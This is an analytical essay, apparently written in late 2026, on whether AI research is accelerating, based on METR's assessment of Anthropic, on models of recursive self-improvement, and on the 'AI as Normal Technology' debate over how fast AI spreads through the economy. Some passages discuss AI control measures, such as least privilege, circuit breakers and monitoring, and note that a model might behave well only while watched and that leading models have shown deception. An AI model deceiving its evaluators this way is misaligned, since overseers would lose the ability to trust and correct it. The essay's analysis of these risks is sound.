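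A convincing plateau would have to appear in several measures and at several companies while their computing power was still growing. A reasonable test is whether the best ECI score gains less than 6 points in a year, the old rate for models without reasoning, and time horizons take longer than seven months to double on tasks hard enough to measure them. Three months of data would not be enough, because the ECI normally gains 3.5 points in that time and the leading models' scores are uncertain by about 3 points in either direction. A full year without progress would leave the best score 14 points below the trend, well outside that uncertainty.

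Observers would also have to rule out a deliberate pause. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Loss could then level off because companies had chosen to stop. Capabilities might still keep rising, because a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, a warning from Anthropic that Lorica reports.

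## Is AI speeding up AI research? The assessment of Anthropic

Most accounts of a sudden catastrophe depend on recursive self-improvement, while accounts of gradual change usually depend on a bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or some part of research that AI does badly. Whether AI is speeding up AI research also affects the chance of a plateau, because companies can't keep quadrupling their spending on computing power until 2030, and faster research could make up for some of the lost growth.

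Most of what the public knows about AI and its risks comes from the companies that build it, as Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic made a partial exception in 2026 by letting METR study its research from the inside.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff had worked on it at the company since 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR did not request or receive access to the models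 themselves, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. That range is METR's judgement, based partly on evidence the public can't see.

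### Where the factor of two comes from

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure, which are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

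The ratio also depends on the period before the acceleration, which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. On METR's graph, the index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, which puts the earlier rate at about 15. If Anthropic's normal rate was 20, the ratio would be only 1.45. The ratio could also be too low, because models already score near the maximum on some of the index's benchmarks, which can hide improvement.

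### One strong model, or a steeper trend?

Some readers suspected that a single model explained much of the rise. Anthropic's largest models used to be called Opus, and in 2026 it added a more capable line called Mythos. Such a jump can make a straight line fitted to the data too steep. For example, if an index normally gains 15 points a year and one exceptional model adds another 10, the index gains 25 points that year, 1.7 times the usual amount, and then 15 again the next year.

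dprkay (2026), a forum user, tested this reading in *dprkay's Shortform* by redrawing METR's graph with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos fitted the data quite well, but only together with a trend about 1.6 times as steep as before. The trend came out slightly steeper, at 1.7 times, if the benefit of using Mythos inside the company took ten weeks to appear. dprkay's best guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. That is well within METR's range, so the strong model reduces the estimate without removing the acceleration.

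Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos with no change in the trend. Anthropic's newer, unreleased models stayed on the steeper line, which rules out that explanation. But there are few of them, their scores come from Anthropic, and the error bars are large. Even dprkay allows that the whole pattern might be noise.

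### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI would have raised it from 1 to 1.8, and other changes would have added the remaining 0.2. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

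Hiring is one of them. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one of those two called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted. The company's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

nostalgebraist offers a different explanation. When OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024, nobody credited coding agents, because they were not yet good enough, and Anthropic's later speed-up was about the same size. Anthropic may simply have been late to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. The best score from any company had not sped up a second time by June 2026, which fits this account.

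METR could test the idea because Anthropic gave it data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, including the computing power used for each. Mowshowitz says the team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it also had little reason to find a large effect. Its judgement therefore deserves more weight than a guess based on public scores. Still, outsiders can't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, because they can't see the data that persuaded METR.

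### Twelve times faster at work, twice as fast overall

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff also estimated how much the best internal model sped up their work. The average estimate for October was about twelvefold, Brinsa reports, but METR gave it little weight. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of problems with its sample size and questions, and because people are poor at estimating such effects.

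Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that one should expect a figure near ten. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If each used to add one unit of progress a year, and computing power still does, algorithms must add three for the total to double from two to four.

Better algorithms require researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model these matter equally, and progress on algorithms grows with the square root of researchers' speed. To make that progress two to three times faster, researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up.

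A tenfold speed-up in this sense is more than having ten times as many researchers, because the researchers would get in each other's way. Cotra compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world.

The match with the Slack polls is weaker than it looks, because the model's results depend heavily on the weight given to researchers' work. For algorithmic progress to speed up 2.5-fold, researchers must work about 6 times as fast (2.5²) if the weight is 0.5, about 4 times as fast if it is 0.7, and about 21 times as fast if it is 0.3. Almost any poll result in that range could have seemed to confirm the model.

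### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said these details were confidential and could speed up other developers. They included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

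Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. That is a reasonable defence for redacting a training method that rivals could copy, but it is harder to accept for a summary figure on how fast algorithms are improving. Governments would learn a good deal from such a figure, and competitors much less.

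Anthropic had also described its progress more cautiously in public than in private. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

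Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold of AI progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thought METR's figures showed that the company had passed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

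Halfway through METR's work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) include this division among their proposed measures. They warn that safety research may speed up less than capabilities research because safety results are harder to measure.

### Google DeepMind's two statements

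Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its research, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt. This suggests a laboratory can automate most of its coding without getting better models any sooner.

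A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International reported the interview on 29 November in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

The two statements may not conflict, because they cover different periods and people use "recursive self-improvement" very loosely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that some definitions require full automation, while others cover any technology that contributes to its own improvement, as almost every technology does. AI that writes code for its successor fits the loose definition even if overall progress is no faster. A measured trend is better evidence than a general remark in an interview, so the October finding should stand for the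 period it covers, though progress at Google may well have sped up since.

OpenAI's record is also ambiguous because, as gw argues, its sudden improvement in pretraining could have come from two years of ordinary human research.

### When progress feeds on itself

A doubling of the pace could be a one-time increase or the start of a runaway process. At twice the old pace, a year's worth of old progress takes six months. If every such year's worth doubled the pace again, the next would take three months and the one after that six weeks, and the pace would become infinite after a year. If each raised the pace by only 20%, this would take three years, and if each lowered it by 10%, it would never happen. Cotra and Mowshowitz both point out that naive extrapolation leads to an extreme result within about a year, but we can't tell from METR's estimate of the present pace which case applies.

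Economists study this with a model of how research produces ideas. Cunningham and colleagues define A as algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling A halves the computing power needed to train a model of given ability. By one measure, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. In a standard form of the model, new improvements arrive at the rate

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to effort. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort brings twice the progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

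Now let AI do the research, so that effort grows in proportion to AI capability, and let capability grow in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L and dividing by A gives the growth rate, apart from a constant:

(dA/dt) / A = A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates only if the returns to research (λ) exceed the rising difficulty of ideas (β). If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 23%. If the values are swapped, each doubling cuts it by about 19%, and progress keeps slowing unless the company adds people or computing power. Even fully automating research would not change this, because automation alone does not make λ larger than β.

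Capability may not rise in proportion to A, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition:

e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1

Here e₁ is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when A rises by 1% and nothing else changes. In the simple model it equals 1 − β. Next, e₂ is the percentage change in that rate when AI capability rises by 1%, and e₃ is the percentage change in capability when A rises by 1%. Because e₂ and e₃ are multiplied, the loop is weak if either is small. AI could be excellent at research and still not start a runaway process if better algorithms barely improved the next model.

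Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the public Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, each point has raised research productivity by about 9%. Over 15 points, roughly a year of progress, gains of 9% a point compound to make research 3.6 times as productive, compared with 8 times at 15% a point.

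The gap is large, but the estimate is rough. It relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which may be too generous. On the other hand, the paper dates from September, before METR's assessment, and finds that the return has been rising. The paper is the best available reason to doubt that a runaway process has already begun, but it gives little reason to rule one out for 2027.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI improves quickly at optimising AI models but much less at other valuable work. Scores on AI research benchmarks would then rise rapidly, with little effect on the rest of the economy.

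### The work that does not get faster

Research has many parts, and AI does not speed them all up equally. If 80% of the work becomes ten times faster and the other 20% does not change, a project that used to take 100 days takes 8 + 20 = 28 days. The whole speeds up about 3.6 times. In general, if a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of the work that speeds up | That share becomes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
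|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |

This arithmetic gives a second way to reconcile Anthropic's two figures. If 55% of research became 12 times faster and the rest stayed the same, research overall would go twice as fast. Even much better AI could then raise the overall speedup only to about 2.2 times, until it could help with the remaining 45%. Cotra's model also turns a large gain for researchers into a doubling overall, and it fits today's numbers equally well. But it has no such limit, so it implies a very different future.

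The fixed shares in the table are probably too pessimistic, because researchers change what they do when part of their work becomes faster. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. But some work will remain hard to avoid, and the most likely bottlenecks are research judgment and computing power for experiments.

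### Computing power for experiments

AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still has to run on chips that AI companies also need to train models and serve customers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if more AI ability is of little use without more computing power for experiments, a shortage of chips will slow the whole research process. This is consistent with OpenAI's records, in which researchers' code output grew much faster than the number of experiments they ran.

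Running the agents also takes computing power. dprkay notes that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use agents most were using at least $7,500 worth a day by mid-August, about double the figure five weeks earlier. Another year of growth at that rate would multiply their use about a thousandfold, which no company could afford. Even if the real cost is a tenth of the listed price, dprkay expects only a few more doublings.

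However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). This is important evidence because METR saw the internal data, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. A shortage that does not take effect within a year could also prevent the long period of accelerating progress that a sudden takeover would require.

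### Research judgment

Someone also has to decide which ideas are worth testing. METR reports that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest this could change soon. Researchers at OpenAI also complained about their agents' judgment.

There is less evidence on judgment than on coding, because most benchmarks test software engineering. Chan and colleagues cite one exception. In a 2025 experiment, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and were sometimes more accurate than human experts. Choosing between two existing ideas is easier than thinking of a good one, but it is a useful part of research.

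Better judgment would also ease the shortage of computing power. If one idea in twenty works, a laboratory has to run about twenty experiments for each success. An AI that could discard the worst three quarters of ideas before they were tested, without losing any good ones, would cut that to five. The laboratory could then make four times as many discoveries with the same chips. Both constraints could ease together, and progress could speed up sharply after a period when faster coding seemed to make little difference.

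## AI as normal technology: how fast the economy absorbs AI

Faster research at AI companies would bring better models sooner, but hospitals, banks and government offices would still have to put them to use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect this to take decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, is the best-known argument that AI will spread slowly. Narayanan (2026) still puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution in his July talk *What will be left for us to work on?* That would make it transformative AI, but much later than most AI companies expect.

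### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the theory of how innovations spread to divide the path from an AI method to its effects on society into four stages. The examples below are from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and more capable models | Large language models | Computing costs; researchers crowding around the same ideas |
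| Innovation | Companies turn models into products | An AI code editor | Products have to be reliable; much know-how is not written down |
| Early adoption | People learn to use the products | Individuals creating simple apps | Habits and skills change slowly |
| Adaptation | Organisations, markets and laws change | Extreme personalisation | Many parties have to agree |

A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, illustrates the gap between a model and a useful product. The software company Epic got good results when it tested the tool on its own data. But one of the inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the model relied partly on the suspicions of the doctors it was supposed to warn. In real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

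Counting users can make early adoption look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this amounted to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Adaptation is the least predictable stage, because it often requires independent organisations to change together. For example, air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone involved knows how costly this is.

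### Electric motors in factories

The main historical precedent is the electric motor. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. According to *The Installation Trap*, an essay on this history, electric motors supplied 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, grew hardly any faster between 1899 and 1919 than before. In the following decade it grew 5.3% a year, enough to raise output by two thirds without any extra labour or capital.

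Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because they were laid out for steam power. A steam engine drove a long central shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine, so the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. At first, most owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. The new layout also gave workers more autonomy and required different hiring and training, which factories had to work out by trial and error.

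Steam was also slow to produce economic gains. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that they came only after 1830, according to an IMF article (2025). Before then, steam-powered industries were too small a part of the economy to raise overall growth.

The comparison with factory electrification fits a company that adds a chatbot to an unchanged procedure and is disappointed with the result. It is a less convincing guide to how long the delay will last. Factories took decades just to install electric motors, whereas more than a billion people already use AI, four years after ChatGPT came out. Redesigning an office procedure also doesn't require a new building. Forty years is probably too long an estimate for most office work, though companies do need to reorganise.

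### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have been through more of the four stages than most AI products. In 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race held by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Google began its own project, now called Waymo, in 2009. In 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years. Elon Musk promised in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Neither happened on time. In 2020, Waymo opened a service with no one at the wheel to the public in part of the Phoenix area.

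The "long tail", the huge number of situations that are each very rare, held the cars back. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of odd situation that a car can't handle, and it meets each kind once in a million miles. It gets into trouble about every thousand miles. Fixing half of them only doubles that distance. To get to a million miles between problems, engineers have to fix 999 of the thousand, and they may have to drive a million miles to see each one once.

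Proving that the car is safe takes even longer. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) uses the American death rate at the time, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

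Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Both improved through a loop in which better performance produced better data. But losing a chess game harms no one, while the car companies could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed.

Self-driving car companies that were careless about safety also did badly. Uber sold its self-driving unit after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of its cars dragged an injured woman along the road in 2023, and General Motors later gave up on the robotaxi service. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that Waymo leads partly because it was more cautious, which is plausible but can't be proved from a handful of companies.

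In February 2026, Waymo said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, up from 50,000 in May 2024. Its weekly rides had doubled about every seven months, although they were still far below 0.1% of American car journeys. The early promises about self-driving cars were wrong by many years, as Narayanan and Kapoor's view would predict, but the recent growth shows that a slow start doesn't have to mean slow growth later. Companies can also learn from mistakes much faster in most office work, where there is no equivalent of a fatal crash and a bad chatbot draft wastes only a few minutes.

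### Why the thesis does not need a plateau

Many readers discovered the essay "AI as Normal Technology" after GPT-5 disappointed them, which Narayanan and Kapoor found strange. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because the obstacles come after capabilities are developed. A single weak model or breakthrough should therefore not make anyone more or less sympathetic to their view.

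Narayanan has since argued that existing models are good enough to transform the economy over a couple of decades, as people gradually remove the obstacles to adoption, even if no better model ever appears. If he is right, a plateau in capabilities would hardly reduce AI's eventual effects.

The "normal technology" thesis is about how fast the economy absorbs AI, so it is hard to test with the measures forecasters usually watch. It isn't weakened when AI completes longer tasks or produces new mathematical proofs, and a flat year on the benchmarks wouldn't support it. The relevant evidence is how many hours people use AI, what they use it for, and whether they can rely on it.

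Narayanan's team at Princeton has tried to measure reliability separately from average accuracy. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, so a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail at random 30% of the time on every task, which would make it useless without supervision. The team also checked whether agents cope with small changes in their surroundings, whether they can tell when they have failed, and whether their failures are recoverable. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

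This would explain why companies that want to replace staff struggle while individuals who use AI as an assistant do well. The difference may not last, since more recent results from OpenAI's research teams show agents succeeding much more often without help.

### Why they think people can stay in control

Whether AI will transform the economy quickly and whether people will lose control of it are separate questions, and the guide says that readers can accept one half of the thesis without the other. On control, Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they deny that a capable system automatically gains power, because people decide what access, money and authority it gets.

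Most discussion of control concerns two extremes: building an AI with perfectly safe goals, or having a person approve every action. Engineers in other fields have many methods in between, and the essay lists a good number of them:

- Under "least privilege", a system gets only the access it needs for its present task.
- Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a set limit, as stock exchanges do during a crash.
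- Audits check a system before and during use, and monitoring alerts people when its behaviour changes.
- Simpler, more dependable AI systems can supervise more capable ones.

Organisations also tend to give AI systems more responsibility gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put such a system in charge of a factory.

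The argument is weakest against a system that behaves well only while people are watching, because it would pass the early tests and get more authority. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. Safety then depends on detection improving at least as fast as deception, and the history of electricity doesn't help us judge whether it will. Their analysis also leaves out military AI, although armed forces have strong reasons to hand decisions to AI quickly.

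### Acemoglu's estimate, and what has changed since

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, produced the best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He uses a standard result that when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving.

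1. About 20% of work tasks, weighted by their value, were open to AI.
2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. In early experiments AI saved about 27% of labour costs. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is 14.4%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

Total factor productivity would therefore be about 0.66% higher after ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn.

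All three inputs date from an earlier generation of AI. The 20% came from a study of what GPT-4 and similar models could speed up, before agents could work for hours on their own. The 23% came from research on computer vision, where a company often had to pay for a custom-built system. General-purpose models need much less custom work, and Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold each year, which makes many more uses worthwhile. The average saving is the least certain input today. Programmers took longer with AI in METR's first trial and probably less time in its second, and few other jobs have had trials with current agents.

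The table repeats the multiplication with invented higher inputs.

| Tasks affected | Average cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 14.4% (Acemoglu) | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 28.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 28.8% | 14.4% | 1.4% |

The figure in the bottom row is more than twenty times Acemoglu's and would mean a historic boom, though one far short of the runaway growth that some people expect from superintelligence. The method counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which accounted for much of electricity's eventual economic effect.

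### What the economy shows in late 2026

AI's effect on the American economy is now easy to see, but it comes mostly from construction. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised US gross domestic product by about 0.3%. The figure is small for such a large building boom because most of the money goes on imports. Extra spending by people whose shares have risen brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity from *using* AI "debatable and not large".

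The AI100 panel similarly found no effect of AI in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and Constantin quotes its verdict that "AI is not yet paying its way". Yet the panel considers software development, mathematics and the creative industries already transformed (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). Both findings can be true if these fields are a small part of the economy, as steam-powered industries were before 1830.

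If people used AI for 20% of their working hours and saved a quarter of the time in those hours, productivity would be roughly 5% higher. Even spread over three years, a rise that large would be easy to see. Since none has appeared, either people use AI for a much smaller share of their work, or it saves them less time, or they spend the saved time on things that don't raise measured output. An effect of half a percent could easily be hidden by ordinary fluctuations in the data.

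Large companies are moving faster than small ones. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. The difference suggests that money, staff and know-how matter, as diffusion theory predicts. If AI's ability were the main obstacle, better models should have helped small companies too. However, respondents may mean very different things by "scaling up".

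Employment has changed most visibly in call centres. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that the number of jobs worldwide had fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left for other jobs on land stayed in customer service, sales or office work, usually for lower pay. But call centres and similar firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their industry association, as The Straits Times reported in November in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*

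A fall of about 2% a year is gradual, especially in a job that seemed an obvious candidate for automation. But it doesn't fit the pattern Narayanan emphasises, in which making work cheaper increases demand for it. He cites radiologists, whose numbers have grown even though the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that AI would soon replace almost all of them. Hospitals order more scans when reading them becomes cheaper, but few people want to make more calls to customer service, so savings there are more likely to eliminate jobs.

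Narayanan's translator example is less clear. In July 2026 he said that translators' employment had stayed roughly stable despite years of good machine translation, but the 2025 essay had listed them among the few occupations with substantial job losses. At least one of these statements needs qualifying, and the disagreement shows how poor the data on single occupations can be.

### The dispute over speed

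Critics object first to the comparison with machinery. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a forum post, argues that AI resembles smartphones, search engines and social media, which spread in years rather than decades. It adds that surveys of adults miss the companies that build AI into their own software, and probably the heaviest users.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how much they use it and for what. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. ChatGPT took roughly another year to grow from 100 million users, which a popular chart shows it reaching in two months, to 200 million.

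The reasoning-model example also supports the critics. OpenAI removed most of that obstacle in August 2025 by letting GPT-5 choose when to use reasoning, and use of reasoning models rose dramatically. Some barriers that look like slow human habits are product flaws that a company can fix in one update, though an update can't remove others, such as laws on who may prescribe medicine.

AI can also help with its own adoption. The essay argued that turning models into products takes a lot of handwritten code. According to the forum post, AI now writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, and some companies write hardly any by hand. The McKinsey survey offers similar evidence, with 32% of respondents saying their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves.

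Unwritten know-how may also be less of an obstacle than it seemed. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) suggests paying people to record themselves at work and training the next model on the recordings. This could work for many office jobs, but it would help less where the delay comes from a regulator, a union agreement or a court's view of who is liable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those delays to outlast the technical ones. They also argue that earlier computers have already sped up the parts of many jobs that AI handles best, so the remaining parts are slow for other reasons.

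### The dispute over human limits

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI alone will greatly surpass people who use AI, except in tasks like chess where speed is decisive. The forum post replies that in chess, the human-computer teams Garry Kasparov promoted after losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 beat the best computers for years, but by around 2013 the human no longer contributed anything.

One of the essay's predictions can settle part of this. It said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance already limits how well anyone can do. The forum post says this prediction is false or soon will be. So far it has held, narrowly. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question on the forecasting site Metaculus,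 a statistical tie. Their lead in spring 2025 was 20 points.

AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to everyone, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). If AI systems now stay level with professional forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor were right that humans are already close to the limit of forecasting accuracy. They were wrong if the systems pull clearly ahead over the next few seasons.

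### Research inside a single company

The comparison with electricity is weakest when AI companies use AI in their own work. The same company invents the method, builds the product, adopts it and reorganises its staff around it, without needing a regulator's permission or having to persuade customers. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before suggests that this kind of diffusion can take months.

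Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had said little in the essay about recursive self-improvement, which he considers central to the dispute. They replied that it would not lead to superintelligence, because the limits on powerful AI lie largely outside the system and better design can't remove them. In a footnote to the guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

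By July 2026 Narayanan was taking the possibility more seriously. He now distinguishes four goals that people often treat as one: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a human, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. Reaching one would not mean reaching the others. A company might use AI to make its models faster and cheaper by testing thousands of small changes and keeping those that work. Replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers would be a very different achievement. Even an extremely capable AI could not skip the clinical trials for a cancer drug, which often take 10 to 15 years.

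The drug example is a good reason to doubt that the whole economy will change within months of a breakthrough, but it does little to answer the fear of sudden catastrophe. Trials, licences and procurement rules slow down uses of AI that need other people's consent, and an AI system or a criminal intent on harm would not seek it. To address that danger, Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on their argument about control.

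Narayanan has become less specific about what would change his mind. A contributor to the forum discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* notes that he once said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. In his July talk he named no milestone, and said only that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs. In October he was still defending the comparison with earlier revolutionary technologies, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

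But his team is running an experiment that could count against his view. They give agents a few thousand dollars and a machine learning problem that human researchers have solved but not yet published, so the agents can't look up the answer. People who have spent months on the problem judge the results. The problems are fairly open-ended, so the agents need judgment and creativity, which he expects AI to lack for a long time.

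## The investment boom and the market fall of November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to pay off over decades, but companies are building it with borrowed money that they have to repay much sooner. In November 2026, many investors began to doubt that profits would arrive in time. AI shares fell steeply, mostly for reasons unrelated to what AI systems could do.

### How the fall unfolded

The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September for the first time in over three years, which made data centres more expensive to finance. In October, OpenAI cut its revenue forecast for 2026 by $20 billion, as Wilkins reported in *AI Bubble Teetering on the Brink* (2026). Then the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, after promising tougher rules for AI and slower construction of data centres.

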